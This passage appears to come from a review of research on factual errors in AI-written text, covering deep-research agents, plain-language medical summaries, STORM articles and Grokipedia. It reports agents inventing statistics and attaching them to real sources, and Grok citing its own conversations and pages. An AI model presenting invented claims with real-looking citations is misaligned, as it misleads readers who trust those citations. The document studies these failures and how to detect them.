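| TrajectoryKit | Searcher, summaries of one page | gpt-oss-20b | 14.9 |
| TrajectoryKit | Researcher | gpt-oss-20b | 50.0 |
| TrajectoryKit | Orchestrator | gpt-oss-20b | 92.5 |

The pages cited in AI-Q's reports support 58.7% of the statements that need a citation, which is much higher than the compounding formula predicts. Multiplying the success rates of AI-Q's summaries, notes and orchestrator gives 0.380 × 0.292 × 0.691, or about 8%.

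The product is so far off mainly because "mistakes" include more than false or altered claims. An accurate note counts as a mistake if it lacks a citation, and so does a claim missing from the researcher's extracts, though the full page may contain it. The text also doesn't pass through the agents in a single line, since AI-Q's researchers read the extracts as well as the summaries, and the orchestrator leaves out much of what the researchers write.

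Hallucinations made up 79% of the mistakes by AI-Q's researcher and 31% of those by its orchestrator, or about 56% and 10% of their sampled sentences. In MS-Agent, about 43% of the researcher's sentences and 48% of the reporter's were hallucinations, and none of the orchestrator's were. Hirsch and colleagues think the orchestrators hallucinate less because they run on stronger models. TrajectoryKit fits this explanation, since it uses the same model throughout and hallucinations dominate at every stage. But nobody has yet tested it directly by running one system with the same strong model in every role.

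The searchers did best when they worked on one page at a time. AI-Q's 62.0% is for summaries of only three search results. Combining pages may well be the hard part, but Tavily, a commercial service, writes those summaries, so its model could also explain the result. The choice of model clearly matters for single pages, where gpt-oss-20b made mistakes about 16 times as often as GPT-5 nano.

The low rates for extracts also reflect an easier test, because an extract copied word for word will usually agree with the page it came from, even if it leaves out the paragraph that defined its terms.

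### Errors that reach the reader

*Citation recall* is the share of statements needing a citation that are supported by the sources they cite. It was 58.7% for AI-Q, 28.5% for MS-Agent and 7.1% for TrajectoryKit.

Tracing attributed 200 of AI-Q's 236 final errors (84.7%) to the orchestrator, 35 (14.8%) to the researcher and 1 (0.4%) to the searcher. In MS-Agent, the orchestrator introduced 52.6% of the errors and the reporter 47.4%. In TrajectoryKit, the orchestrator introduced all the errors.

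AI-Q's orchestrator makes mistakes less than half as often as its researcher, so its 84.7% share of the errors looks surprisingly large. One reason is that every sentence in the report passes through the orchestrator, while many of the researcher's errors never reach the report. Another is that tracing works backward from the finished report and stops at the first fault. If the researcher invents a claim and the orchestrator repeats it without a citation, tracing assigns the error to the orchestrator without checking the researcher. The 84.7% therefore measures how often the orchestrator made the last mistake, and the researcher probably contributed to more than 14.8% of the errors.

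Low citation recall can come from hallucinations or from faulty citations. MS-Agent's reports sometimes cite the internal code of a note instead of a web page, and Hirsch and colleagues ignore these citations because a reader can't use them. Only about 11% of MS-Agent's final errors are hallucinations, compared with 31% for AI-Q and 95% for TrajectoryKit. If these shares apply to all unsupported statements, hallucinations make up about 8% of the statements in MS-Agent's reports, 13% in AI-Q's and 88% in TrajectoryKit's. The figure for MS-Agent is probably too low, because its orchestrator's citation errors can hide the reporter's hallucinations.

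TrajectoryKit's orchestrator typically invents a precise statistic and attaches it to a real source that does not contain it. Its reports still got quality scores competitive with MS-Agent's, so a report can score well on quality even when almost none of its citations support its claims.

One of AI-Q's reports covered the US Space Force's work in the region between the Earth and the Moon. In its summary of the pages it had found, the search service wrote that a new office would share its tracking data with NASA and other bodies and put the data into joint databases. None of the pages contained these commitments. A researcher repeated the claim about databases and added the URLs of two real articles that the searcher had supplied. The orchestrator then wrote that "public reporting indicates" plans to put tracking data into shared databases, and cited three articles.

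The orchestrator's sentence matches the researcher's note, and the note matches the summary, so both agents pass the test. Only comparing the summary with the original pages reveals that the claim was invented. By then the claim has three citations and a phrase that makes it sound widely reported. This is probably the one error traced to AI-Q's searcher.

AI-Q has a built-in citation check, but it would not have helped here. According to NVIDIA, the software compares each URL in the report with a record of the pages the search tools returned, and removes any it cannot match. This catches invented links, but the check does not read the pages, so an invented claim that cites a real article gets through.

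In another chain, a researcher wrote instructions for a feature of Google's cloud software that does not exist, with made-up commands, and cited Google's real documentation. The orchestrator reduced this to a vague remark about scheduling, which made the error harder to find. Anyone who typed in the commands would have discovered the problem at once, but readers of the summary had no commands to try.

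These agents passed on false claims much as the models in Zeng's relay passed on a wrong name, though in the relay the planted error did not spread to the other facts in the message. Zeng also had a strong model analyse the brief at every handover, which changed accuracy by less than two percentage points. He suggests that large losses of accuracy require either a weak model or a task that transforms the text. An orchestrator transforms its notes, which may be why GPT-5.2 still introduced errors of its own.

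*Where Do Deep-Research Agents Go Wrong?* examines 2,790 runs in which agents searched for short answers. Experts, with help from language models, marked the steps that harmed the reasoning. They found at least one such step in 67.7% of all runs and in 36.9% of the runs that ended with the right answer. Agents made errors much less often when searching than when choosing between candidates or writing the final answer. This agrees with Hirsch and colleagues' conclusion that writing is riskier than fetching.

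Zhan, Fan and colleagues (2026) found in *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?* that, in the Gemini and OpenAI research agents, more than 57% of the errors that led to later ones came in the first third of the run. This is compatible with the orchestrator dropping citations at the end, because an early false claim can shape the research before then. But in the five systems whose planning the researchers could see, only 0.2% to 1.8% of the planned steps rested on an earlier hallucination, even though the researchers had chosen questions that tended to provoke hallucinations.

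Later agents can also remove errors. *Hallucination Cascade* (Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues, 2026) reports that in three-agent chains where each agent refined the answers before it, a hallucination score fell from 0.422 to 0.272, though factual accuracy also fell, from 0.789 to 0.769.

### Two fixes

Hirsch and colleagues then tried two changes to AI-Q, separately, on all 50 English questions in the benchmark. They had found that extracts were the most reliable text in the system and researchers' notes the least. AI-Q's researchers already attached raw extracts from their cited pages to the end of each note, so the first change deleted the notes and kept the extracts. The second added a sentence to the orchestrator's instructions telling it not to use information without citations.

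*Citation precision* is the share of the citations given that support the statement they are attached to.

| Version of AI-Q | Citation recall (%) | Citation precision (%) | Report quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 64.5 | 87.6 | 52.6 |
| Extracts instead of notes | 69.7 | 94.1 | 52.4 |
| No uncited information | 69.6 | 91.0 | 52.6 |

Both changes raised recall by about five points without lowering the quality score. Each recall figure has a standard error of three to four points, though, so the evidence for the gain is weaker than it looks. All versions answered the same questions, so a question-by-question comparison might give a clearer result, but Hirsch and colleagues do not report one. The choice of questions mattered about as much as the fixes. The unchanged system scored 58.7% on the original 20 questions and 64.5% on all 50.

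The instruction to avoid uncited information seems to have reduced missing citations but not hallucinations. Uncited outputs fell from 48% to 13% of the orchestrator's errors, while hallucinations rose from 30% to 40%. Because there were fewer errors overall, the orchestrator's hallucinations stayed at about 9% of all statements, by a rough calculation that combines results from the 20 questions and the 50. The researcher's share of the errors rose from 14.8% to 23.0%. Some of that rise may come from errors that the orchestrator's missing citations had previously hidden.

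Replacing notes with extracts addresses a different problem, the loss of information in handovers, and an experiment supports it. In *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (Liu, 2026), models played 56 small text games with hidden rules. In one version, a single agent played eight times and remembered everything. In another, eight agents played once each and left the next a note of at most 300 characters. All six models learned less in the chain, and the notes lost between 19% and 48% of the gain from a full history.

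Liu then let the writer of each note read the complete record of earlier games, while the next player still received only 300 characters. In the games with the largest losses, this recovered 70% to 82% of the loss for the stronger models. Most of that loss therefore came from summarising summaries, and the rest from the length limit. Asking writers to record their evidence or keep a structured list changed little. An instruction can remind a model to copy a citation in its input, but it can't restore details that an earlier note left out.

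Report writing differs from these games because a researcher's note usually summarises pages directly instead of building on seven earlier notes. Anthropic nevertheless gives similar advice to people building research systems, recommending that subagents save their work to files and pass the lead agent a reference, so that the lead agent does not have to retell everything. This reduces what is lost on the way to the report, but any error in the saved file remains.

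NVIDIA's *Architecture Overview* describes a later version of AI-Q, in which a separate writer agent produces the final report and users can turn off the citation check. An audit of that version would need to test the writer separately, because the errors that Hirsch and colleagues traced to the orchestrator may now start with the writer.

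## Background that plain-language medical summaries add

Hirsch and colleagues count it as a hallucination when a research agent adds a fact missing from its inputs. Writers of plain-language medical summaries add such facts on purpose. Cochrane, which publishes systematic reviews of medical research, requires a summary of every review for readers without a scientific background. Those readers may need to learn what gout is before they can understand a review of gout treatments, and the abstract may not explain it because doctors already know.

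Besides restating the source in easier words, the writer of a plain-language medical summary may add something the source does not contain, such as a definition or the history of a disease. Someone checking the summary can compare a simplified sentence with the source, but has to look elsewhere to find out whether an added one is true.

### How much human writers add

*PlainQAFact* (You and Guo, 2025) measured how much people add when they write plain-language summaries. The study selected 200 highly readable summaries, mainly of Cochrane reviews, and paired each with the abstract of the same review. Four annotators with biomedical degrees then marked every summary sentence as a simplification or an explanation. An explanation contains something that the abstract does not mention, paraphrase or imply.

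The dataset, PlainFact, has 2,740 sentences, of which 1,213 (44%) are explanations. For 796 of the explanations (66%), the annotators found no related sentence in the abstract, so nobody could verify them from it. These make up 29% of all the sentences.

The annotators also recorded what each sentence does.

| Role of the sentence | Explanations | Simplifications |
|---|---|---|
| Gives background | 533 | 329 |
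| Defines a term | 82 | 44 |
| Describes methods or results | 512 | 1,107 |
| Gives an example | 10 | 3 |
| Other | 76 | 44 |

Definitions are rare, and 42% of the explanations describe methods or results that the abstract leaves out, rather than background. The writers probably took these from the full review, which they had written themselves. A model that receives only the abstract must take any result it adds from its memory or from another document. The 44% is therefore a poor guide to how much a model can safely add. It also doesn't measure how often the additions are right, because You and Guo assumed that all 200 summaries were accurate.

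Simplifying and adding are hard to tell apart. Two annotators labelled each summary separately, and their kappa for this label was 0.43, compared with an average of 0.73 in the medical audits of quotations. If each annotator called about 44% of sentences explanations, a kappa of 0.43 means they agreed on about 72% of sentences, compared with the 51% expected by chance. A third person settled the disagreements, and depending on those decisions, the share of explanations could have been anywhere from about 30% to 58%.

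Some disputes arose because an annotator overlooked a sentence in the abstract, but others are harder to settle. One summary states that RDS, a breathing disorder of newborns, is the most common cause of illness and death among babies born before 34 weeks. The abstract describes it as the most important cause in "preterm infants". One annotator considered this a simplification, but the final label was "explanation" because the abstract doesn't mention 34 weeks. Doctors usually count babies born before 37 weeks as preterm, so the summary covers a narrower group than the abstract. A writer who puts a technical term into everyday words often has to choose a definition, and that choice can change the claim.

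### Two early experiments with retrieved background

A system can look up background instead of relying on the model's memory. Guo, Qiu and colleagues (2022) tried this in *Retrieval Augmentation of Large Language Models for Lay Language Generation*, using 62,886 pairs of abstracts and lay summaries from 12 journals. To study background, they selected opening passages of summaries that contained sentences with no match in the abstract. Two annotators checked 250 of these passages and found outside information in 62.8% of them. Most of it explained why the topic matters.

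They trained versions of BART, a language model that predates ChatGPT, to write such passages. One version received definitions of terms in the abstract from the UMLS, a medical vocabulary. Another received Wikipedia definitions of three keywords, and a third received the five Wikipedia passages closest in meaning to the abstract. On a measure of similarity in meaning, the two versions that used Wikipedia came closer to the human-written text than plain BART did. In a later revision, the team added GPT-4 and Llama 2. These models wrote simpler text, but it was less similar to the human text, and adding Wikipedia definitions to the prompt reduced the similarity further.

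According to the paper's abstract, retrieving passages from Wikipedia improved quality and simplicity "while maintaining factual correctness". The evidence for factual correctness is thin. Twelve people without biomedical training rated summaries of four texts, with one question on whether the information was correct compared with the original. Their agreement was modest, at 0.40 on a scale where 1 is perfect.

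Raters like these can notice when a sentence contradicts the original, but they can't easily tell whether an added fact is true. In one example, Marburg virus disease kills up to 90% of patients, according to the original. The version with Wikipedia definitions has a false claim that infected mosquitoes transmit the virus, and the version with Wikipedia passages has a false claim that it causes Ebola virus disease. Neither addition contradicts the original, so a lay rater could accept them. Guo and colleagues point out the Ebola error and suggest recruiting medical experts for future ratings.

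In *Background Knowledge Grounding for Readable, Relevant, and Factual Biomedical Lay Summaries*, Rosati (2023) gave a model the first 8,192 tokens of an article from *eLife* or *PLOS*, along with up to 8,192 tokens of text retrieved from the UMLS, Wikipedia, Simple English Wikipedia and scientific abstracts. Rosati compared this with giving the model only the first 8,192 tokens of the article, or 16,384 tokens of the article and no retrieved text.

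For the two readability scores in the table, lower means easier text, and the Flesch-Kincaid score is roughly a school grade. For the two accuracy scores, higher is better.

| Input | Dale-Chall | Flesch-Kincaid | BARTScore | SummaC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8,192 tokens of the article | 12.36 | 15.51 | −2.21 | 21.37 |
| The same plus retrieved background | 12.29 | 15.42 | −2.28 | 21.36 |
| 16,384 tokens of the article | 12.24 | 15.32 | −2.22 | 21.34 |

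Rosati concludes that retrieved background mainly improved readability and did not improve accuracy. The readability gain was tiny, and giving the model more of the article helped slightly more. Retrieval had a larger effect when GPT-3.5 wrote the summaries without special training. Definitions from the UMLS or text from Simple English Wikipedia lowered the reading grade from 14.15 to about 13.4, but every kind of retrieved text also lowered the BARTScore, from −3.08 to between −3.35 and −3.75.

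That drop doesn't prove that the summaries became less accurate. Rosati explains that both accuracy scores compare a summary only with the article, so a true definition that the article lacks can lower a summary's scores. You and Guo later tested this problem on 88 model-written summaries in which experts had marked every addition as true. Deleting the sentences with those additions raised the scores on three of five common metrics by 1.9% to 6.0%. So neither of the two early experiments shows whether the added facts were true.

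*The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues, 2026) defines the two standards that get mixed up here. Let *R* be the reference text and *c* a claim in the text under test.

- The text is unfaithful if *R* fails to support at least one *c*.
- The text is factually incorrect if *R* contradicts at least one *c*, or if at least one *c* is a specific claim that is false.

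Checking a text for faithfulness to its reference and checking it for factual correctness can produce different labels when the text adds something true that the reference doesn't contain. Valjakka and colleagues had people label 900 answers to general-knowledge questions, then asked seven language models to label them too. When the instructions asked the models to check for support in the reference, they tended to flag true additions as hallucinations. Asking about factual correctness instead usually brought their labels closer to the human ones. The researchers note that faithfulness is often the right standard for a summary. But a plain-language summary also adds background that isn't in the source, so faithfulness is the right standard for only some of its sentences.

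### How PlainQAFact checks a summary

You and Guo designed their metric, PlainQAFact, to treat the two kinds of sentence differently. It works in five steps.

1. Sort the sentences. A small model trained on the annotators' labels marks each sentence as a simplification or an explanation. It was right for 77% of the test sentences, which is about as well as the annotators agreed with each other.
2. Collect evidence. For a simplification, the evidence is the abstract. For an explanation, the software adds the closest passages from medical textbooks and from StatPearls, a collection of reference articles for clinicians.
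3. Write questions. A model picks key phrases from the sentence, and a second model writes questions that those phrases answer. The software drops any question that the summary itself can't answer.
4. Answer them from the evidence. Another model looks for the answer to each question and copies it out.
5. Compare the answers. The software scores how close each copied answer is in meaning to the original phrase.

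The score for the whole summary is

(*s* × *n*ₛ + *e* × *n*ₑ) / (*n*ₛ + *n*ₑ),

where *s* and *e* are the average scores of the simplifications and the explanations, and *n*ₛ and *n*ₑ are how many of each there are.

Two examples from You and Guo's error analysis show how rough the comparison can be. One summary mentions limiting the availability of sugary drinks in schools. The software generated the question "Limits to the availability of what in schools?" and took the answer "nutrient-poor or high-sugar goods" from the retrieved passage. You and Guo present this as a success, although the passage covers a much wider range of products and includes a caveat that more data is needed. Another summary correctly describes a contraceptive patch as a small, thin, adhesive square. The software generated a question about what kind of square it was, retrieved a passage about dressings for skin grafts,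 and answered "Nonstick dressing Petrolatum-infused gauze strip", so the true sentence got a low score.

To test the metric, You and Guo had GPT-4o make a false version of each accurate summary by altering every sentence, for instance by changing two methods of birth control to five. The table gives the AUC, the chance (in percent) that a metric scores a random accurate summary above a random false one, where guessing would give 50. People wrote the summaries in PlainFact and in CELLS, Guo and colleagues' collection. The summaries in FareBio come from seven language models and contain errors the models made themselves.

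| Metric | PlainFact | CELLS | FareBio |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, asked to rate accuracy | 99.2 | 99.3 | 75.7 |
| PlainQAFact | 96.4 | 93.8 | 66.1 |
| QAFactEval | 96.4 | 93.5 | 81.6 |
| AlignScore | 92.5 | 89.6 | 81.0 |
| Llama 3.1, asked to rate accuracy | 85.3 | 83.4 | 83.0 |
| SummaC | 74.1 | 67.6 | 82.5 |
| QuestEval | 70.1 | 66.4 | 86.4 |
| DAE | 51.7 | 55.0 | 53.4 |

PlainQAFact clearly outperforms some of the older metrics on human-written summaries. But it performs only about as well as QAFactEval, which also works by question answering but looks for answers in the source alone. On summaries containing only explanations, where retrieval should help most, PlainQAFact scored 83.3 and QAFactEval scored 79.3, a difference that was not significant (p = 0.056). GPT-4o scored 88.7, though its ratings varied much more from run to run.

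Retrieval seems to help. When You and Guo ran PlainQAFact on explanations with only the abstract as evidence, its AUC was 72.7. Adding the textbooks and StatPearls raised it to 81.0. Simplifications, which don't need retrieval, make up more than half of a typical summary, so the gain for whole summaries was only about two points.

The paper's abstract states that PlainQAFact "consistently outperforms" existing metrics in every setting, but on FareBio it came second to last. You and Guo attribute this partly to faulty labels in that dataset, which they blamed for 48% of the disagreements in a sample. Another 15% arose because the software hadn't picked out numbers to ask about. But faulty labels would affect the other metrics too, and most of those did better. FareBio is small and the uncertainty is wide (48.8 to 82.1 for PlainQAFact), but it is the only one of the three collections with errors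 that models made unprompted. A metric that can spot 200 summaries with an error planted in every sentence may still miss a single wrong figure in an otherwise accurate report.

### Newer models

*Lessons from the TREC Plain Language Adaptation of Biomedical Abstracts (PLABA) track* (2025) describes a competition in which twelve teams' systems rewrote abstracts in plain language, sentence by sentence. Human judges found that the best systems rivalled people on accuracy and completeness, but not on simplicity or brevity.

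Readers may even prefer a model's summaries to human ones. Ágústsdóttir, Rosenberg and Baker (2025), in *ChatGPT‐4o Compared With Human Researchers in Writing Plain‐Language Summaries for Cochrane Reviews*, gave assessors 18 published summaries and 18 by ChatGPT-4o without saying who wrote which. The assessors judged the model's summaries good enough to submit in 64% of cases and the human ones in 36%. They rated how informative, readable and detailed the summaries were, and two of them also checked the summaries against Cochrane's writing guidance. None of the ratings covered accuracy, so the trial doesn't show whether ChatGPT added anything false.

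In *ReLay*, Chan, Han and colleagues (2026) scored added claims separately from restated ones. Five models wrote summaries of Cochrane abstracts, and software split each summary into claims that restate the abstract and claims that add an explanation. GPT-5.2 then judged the restated claims against the abstract and the added claims against five extracts from PubMed papers, giving 1 for full support, 0.5 for partial support and 0 for none. In a sample of 77 claims, its verdict matched the majority verdict of three medical annotators 91% of the time.

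The last column covers summaries that the models tailored to a reader using survey answers about health knowledge, interests and background.

| Model | Restated claims | Added claims | Added claims, tailored summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.976 | 0.642 | 0.509 |
| MedGemma 27B | 0.964 | 0.606 | 0.505 |
| GPT-4o | 0.952 | 0.671 | 0.515 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.943 | 0.628 | 0.550 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.919 | 0.596 | 0.456 |

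Every model restated the abstract far more reliably than it added to it. GPT-5.2 was the best at restating, but its additions had no more support than those of the older GPT-4o. Some of the additions scored as unsupported may be true, because research papers rarely spell out basic facts and five extracts can easily miss support for a true statement. A score of 0.642 therefore doesn't mean that a third of the additions were false. These limits are less likely to explain the drop in the last column, since the same method produced both scores. With tailoring, GPT-5.2 met 55% of readers' requests for definitions, background or examples, up from 33%, but these summaries also contained more unsupported claims.

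Retrieval has not obviously solved the problem. Evgin, Karadeniz and Yıldız (2026), in *Improving Health Literacy through Lay Summarization of Radiological Reports*, had two small models explain 5,000 X-ray and scan reports to patients, with and without the first sentence of a Wikipedia entry for each medical term. On a metric that checks each claim against the report, retrieval lowered the better model's score from 0.66 to 0.41. True background probably accounts for part of that drop, as it may have in Rosati's experiment. But the researchers found that the software sometimes fetched the entry for a different thing with the same name, and that unrelated material got into some summaries even though the prompt told the models to ignore it. GPT-4 seems to have made a similar mistake when Guo and colleagues gave it Wikipedia definitions and it wrote that the Zika virus affects a gene in fruit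 flies.

### True additions that mislead

An added statement can be true and easy to support from a textbook, yet still mislead readers about what a study found. Chan and colleagues found a likely case when they tested summaries on 50 people without medical training. Each participant read three expert-written Cochrane summaries. For three other reviews, participants first questioned a GPT-5.2 chatbot and then read a summary it had tailored to their questions. After each summary, participants answered questions about the review.

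One of the reviews looked at ways to help childcare centres adopt programmes on healthy eating and exercise, and found little or no effect on what the children ate or how active they were. The chatbot told a participant what such programmes often include, and the participant then chose answers opposite to the review's conclusions.

Suppose the chatbot had written that these programmes often train staff to serve healthier meals. That is plausible, and PlainQAFact would probably mark it as an explanation, find support in a textbook and score it well. It would also pass a rule that every claim must be either in the source or true. But a reader who hears about trained staff and better food will expect the children to have eaten better, and the review found that they mostly didn't. Spin can create the same impression through the wording of the results, but this added background could do so even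 if the results were worded perfectly.

In another case, a participant asked about acetylcysteine and carbocysteine, two drugs that thin mucus. The chatbot stressed that doctors recommend them for children over two. The next question was about safety in children under two, but the participant picked the older group.

These cases are suggestive at best. Only five of the 50 participants scored more than one point lower after using the chatbot, and those five had done unusually well on the earlier summaries, so some of their decline may be a return to their normal level. On average, participants scored 9.83 out of 12 with the chatbot and tailored summary, compared with 9.03 with the expert summaries. The expert summaries always came first, so practice may explain some of that gain, but the added explanations probably helped more people than they confused.

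Participants' ratings of a summary, including how faithful it seemed, barely correlated with how well they understood it, so ratings are a poor way to find confused readers. Chan and colleagues noticed the childcare case only because they had asked participants what the review found. Someone checking a summary with a lot of added background could do the same by giving it to a few people who haven't seen the abstract and asking them whether the treatment worked.

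## Encyclopedia articles that models write from other pages

As in the childcare example, a true statement can mislead when it appears next to accurate findings. A model that writes an encyclopedia article creates many more of these combinations because it joins material from dozens of pages.

In *Assisting in Writing Wikipedia-like Articles From Scratch with Large Language Models*, Shao, Jiang and colleagues (2024) tested STORM, a four-step system they built at Stanford University on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Those models are now old, but the study is still useful because experienced Wikipedia editors read STORM's articles and explained what was wrong with them.

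1. Find perspectives. The model lists related topics and reads the tables of contents of their Wikipedia articles. From these it picks five points of view on the topic. For an Olympic opening ceremony, one might be an event planner's. The system adds a sixth that covers the basic facts.
2. Ask questions. For each perspective, the model plays both a Wikipedia writer and an expert. The writer asks up to five questions, each one building on the earlier answers. The expert turns each question into web searches, drops sites that fail a filter based on Wikipedia's guideline on reliable sources, and answers from the rest.
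3. Write an outline. The model drafts one from memory and revises it using the conversations.
4. Write the article. For each section, software picks the collected pages closest in meaning to the headings, and GPT-4 writes the section with citations. The model then cuts repetition and adds an introduction.

The researchers chose 100 topics with recent, high-quality Wikipedia articles and kept those articles out of the search results. STORM collected about 100 sources per topic, compared with 40 when the model generated all its questions at once.

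STORM's citation recall was 84.8% and its citation precision 85.2%. A small model, Mistral 7B, judged whether the cited passages supported each sentence. The research system AI-Q had a recall of 58.7%, but the judges and the tasks were different, so the two recall figures can't be used to rank the systems.

One of the researchers read every unsupported sentence in ten of the articles. The most common fault was a connection that the source did not make. One article stated that religion had always been the most important part of life in Lahaina, a town in Hawaii, and cited a page about Hawaiian religion that never mentions Lahaina. Other sentences paraphrased the source inaccurately. One article stated that the Crimean Bridge was completed in June 2020, but according to the source, the bridge opened to freight trains that month, and a passenger train had crossed it the previous December.

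### What Wikipedia editors objected to

Ten Wikipedia editors compared STORM's articles with those of a simpler system on 20 topics, with two editors judging each topic. They preferred STORM's in 26 of the 40 comparisons and rated 70% of its articles as well organised, compared with 45% for the simpler system. They found the articles about equally easy to verify, scoring STORM's 3.80 and the simpler system's 3.85 on a seven-point scale. All ten thought STORM would help them prepare to write an article.

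Seven of the ten complained that the articles sounded emotional or biased. One counted 17 uses of the word "significant" in the Lahaina article. Shao and colleagues blame the web pages that STORM reads, many of which are promotional. The model may also contribute to the tone, but they did not test the two explanations separately.

An article on the film *Gehraiyaan* described a festival as "highlighting the power of stories in reshaping narratives about communities". The editor conceded that the source "technically" contained this but objected to an encyclopedia asserting it. The sentence would pass the test that Rashkin and colleagues proposed, because it is acceptable with "According to the source" in front of it. The article omitted those words and so presented a promoter's opinion as fact.

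The editors also complained 11 times about unrelated material. An article on the 2022 final of Australia's main football league contained a long digression about the band KISS. An article on Typhoon Hinnamnor discussed American opinion polls and climate change, and an editor wrote that it should not link the typhoon to climate change unless a source did.

Checking an article one sentence at a time can easily miss an unsupported claim that two sentences imply together. Suppose an article states that Typhoon Hinnamnor was one of the strongest storms of its year, and then that climate change is making strong typhoons more common. Each sentence cites a page that supports it. Many readers will conclude that climate change made Hinnamnor stronger, which neither page states. The checker never tests that conclusion because no sentence in the article contains it.

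The Lahaina sentence failed the check because it stated the false link explicitly. The same check would probably pass an article that only implied the link, by describing Hawaiian religion in one sentence and daily life in Lahaina in the next. To catch this, a checker would have to write out what the whole paragraph implies and look for a source that states it.

Checking sentences one at a time can also miss contradictions between them. STORM's sample article on the drummer Taylor Hawkins gives him two younger siblings, one of them a sister named Heather. Two paragraphs later, it credits his "older sister Heather" with taking care of the family. The sentences cite different sources, so a checker that compares each one only with its own source would not detect the conflict.

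### Wikipedia's rule on combining sources

Wikipedia's policy *No original research* forbids improper synthesis, which means combining sources to state or imply a conclusion that none of them states. In the policy's example, an editor writes that the United Nations' stated aim is to maintain international peace and security, *but* that there have been 160 wars since its creation. Both facts may have reliable sources, yet the sentence implies that the UN has failed. If the editor replaces "but" with "and" and writes "only 160 wars", the same facts imply that it has succeeded.

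Wikipedia's rule would be too strict for many kinds of writing. People write review articles largely to draw conclusions that no single study could support. But a review has named authors who take responsibility for those conclusions, and readers can argue with them. Most Wikipedia editors are anonymous, so readers can only check the sources. Readers of a model's article are in much the same position. It would be reasonable to hold the model to the same rule, or at least to make it label its own conclusions so that the citations do not seem to support them.

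### How much of Grokipedia comes from Wikipedia

Elon Musk's company xAI launched Grokipedia on 27 October 2025. Its chatbot, Grok, writes the articles. Musk had called Wikipedia an "extension of legacy media propaganda" and promised "the truth, the whole truth and nothing but the truth". According to Adair (2026), in *Elon Musk’s Grokipedia is littered with mistakes*, he also wanted a more complete and more balanced encyclopedia, and he described programmers telling Grok to go through Wikipedia's million most popular articles and "add, modify, and delete".

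Wikipedia has gaps and biases to correct. *Epistemic Substitution* (Mehdizadeh, Khazaee and Hilbert, 2026) mentions a shortage of women among Wikipedia's editors, uneven coverage of countries and languages, and undisclosed paid editing. Adair, who created the fact-checking site PolitiFact, found that Wikipedia's article about him dwelt on trivial events and contained no criticism of his work. He thinks Grokipedia is good at finding details that Wikipedia lacks.

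Triedman and Mantzarlis (2025), in *What did Elon change?*, downloaded 883,858 Grokipedia articles, almost the whole site, within three days of its launch. Of these, 56% had a notice at the bottom that the text is adapted from Wikipedia. They scored how close in meaning each article's passages were to Wikipedia's, with 1 as a perfect match. The average was 0.90 for articles with the notice and 0.77 for the rest.

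Some articles without the notice are also copies. The article on the Mejia Thermal Power Station in India repeats Wikipedia's text, including the mistake "Commissioned on 1996". Like the misprints that Simkin and Roychowdhury traced through physics papers, the shared mistake is hard to explain without copying.

Hadad, Loru and colleagues (2026), in *Wikipedia and Grokipedia*, used the notice to sort articles into copied and rewritten ones. The notice is only a rough guide, because of cases like Mejia and because articles that carry it also have a log of Grok's changes. With other factors held constant, they estimated that a Wikipedia page with few readers had a 0.5% chance of appearing in Grokipedia and one with very many had an 83% chance. Among the pages that did appear, the number of references best predicted rewriting. Pages where editors had recently undone each other's changes were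 also more likely to be rewritten, and popular pages were less likely to be.

Triedman and Mantzarlis similarly found that 93% of the articles on topics that Wikipedia lists as controversial lacked the notice. Grok therefore seems to have rewritten mainly the articles that people had sourced and argued over the most. A qualifier in such an article may well be the result of a long dispute, and a model that rewrites the sentence can drop the qualifier without any information about why it was there.

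### What Grokipedia cites

Wikipedia's editors keep a list of frequently discussed sources and rate their reliability. Triedman and Mantzarlis counted how often each encyclopedia cited the sources on the list.

| Editors' rating | Share of Wikipedia's citations (%) | Share of Grokipedia's citations (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Generally reliable | 12.7 | 7.7 |
| Generally unreliable | 2.9 | 5.4 |
| Blacklisted | 0.04 | 0.1 |

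At least one blacklisted source appears in 5.5% of Grokipedia's articles, compared with 0.6% of Wikipedia's. Part of the gap arises because Grokipedia's articles are longer and have about twice as many citations, but that alone would only roughly double Wikipedia's 0.6%. The rest comes from Grok's choice of sources.

The ratings come from editors whom Musk accuses of bias, so they are not neutral in the dispute. Triedman and Mantzarlis therefore also used scores that combine several outside ratings of news sites. By that measure, 27.4% of Wikipedia's citations and 21.3% of Grokipedia's went to the more reliable sites. Neither set of ratings covers most of the citations.

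Mehdizadeh and colleagues studied newer articles, collected in September 2026. They matched 1,000 of Wikipedia's most heavily revised pages with Grokipedia's articles on the same topics and had a language model sort nearly 600,000 citations by type of source. News made up 43.5% of Wikipedia's citations and 30.9% of Grokipedia's, and academic work made up about 27% and 10%, respectively. The share of posts, personal blogs and other content from private individuals was 4.9 times as high in Grokipedia.

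The two studies seem to disagree about academic sources because they measured them differently. Triedman and Mantzarlis counted websites and found 19 academic ones among Grokipedia's 100 most-cited sites, but only two among Wikipedia's. Mehdizadeh and colleagues classified the cited works themselves. In their study, about 10% of Wikipedia's citations link to books on Google Books or the Internet Archive, and most of those books are scholarly, but a count of academic websites misses them.

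Grokipedia also has an unusually steady citation rate, about 21 per 1,000 words regardless of subject, while Wikipedia's varies a great deal. Mehdizadeh and colleagues think this is consistent with a "mechanical quota", though they can't see how the system works. If they are right, Grok adds references to maintain a rate, whether or not a sentence needs one.

Some of Grokipedia's sources are Grok's own writing. Triedman and Mantzarlis found 1,050 citations to conversations with the chatbot that users had shared on X. In one, a user asked Grok to "dig up some dirt" on Guy Verhofstadt, a former prime minister of Belgium. Grokipedia's article on Verhofstadt cites that conversation for a claim about a food contamination scandal. Grok's answer does contain the claim, so the citation would pass a check, but it adds no evidence because Grok wrote both texts.

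By September 2026, Grokipedia was also citing its own pages. Mehdizadeh and colleagues counted 269 such citations, in 29 of the 1,000 articles. They found none in 69 articles saved in November 2025, but that is weak evidence that the practice is new. If it had been equally common then, a sample that small would still have had about a 13% chance of containing none.

### What rewriting does to framing

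Hadad and colleagues compared how the two encyclopedias present people and organisations in 395 articles on American politics, geopolitics and conspiracy theories. Their software reduced sentences to who did what to whom and whether the act was supportive, hostile or neutral. For more than three-quarters of the prominent actors, the balance of support and hostility was nearly the same in both.

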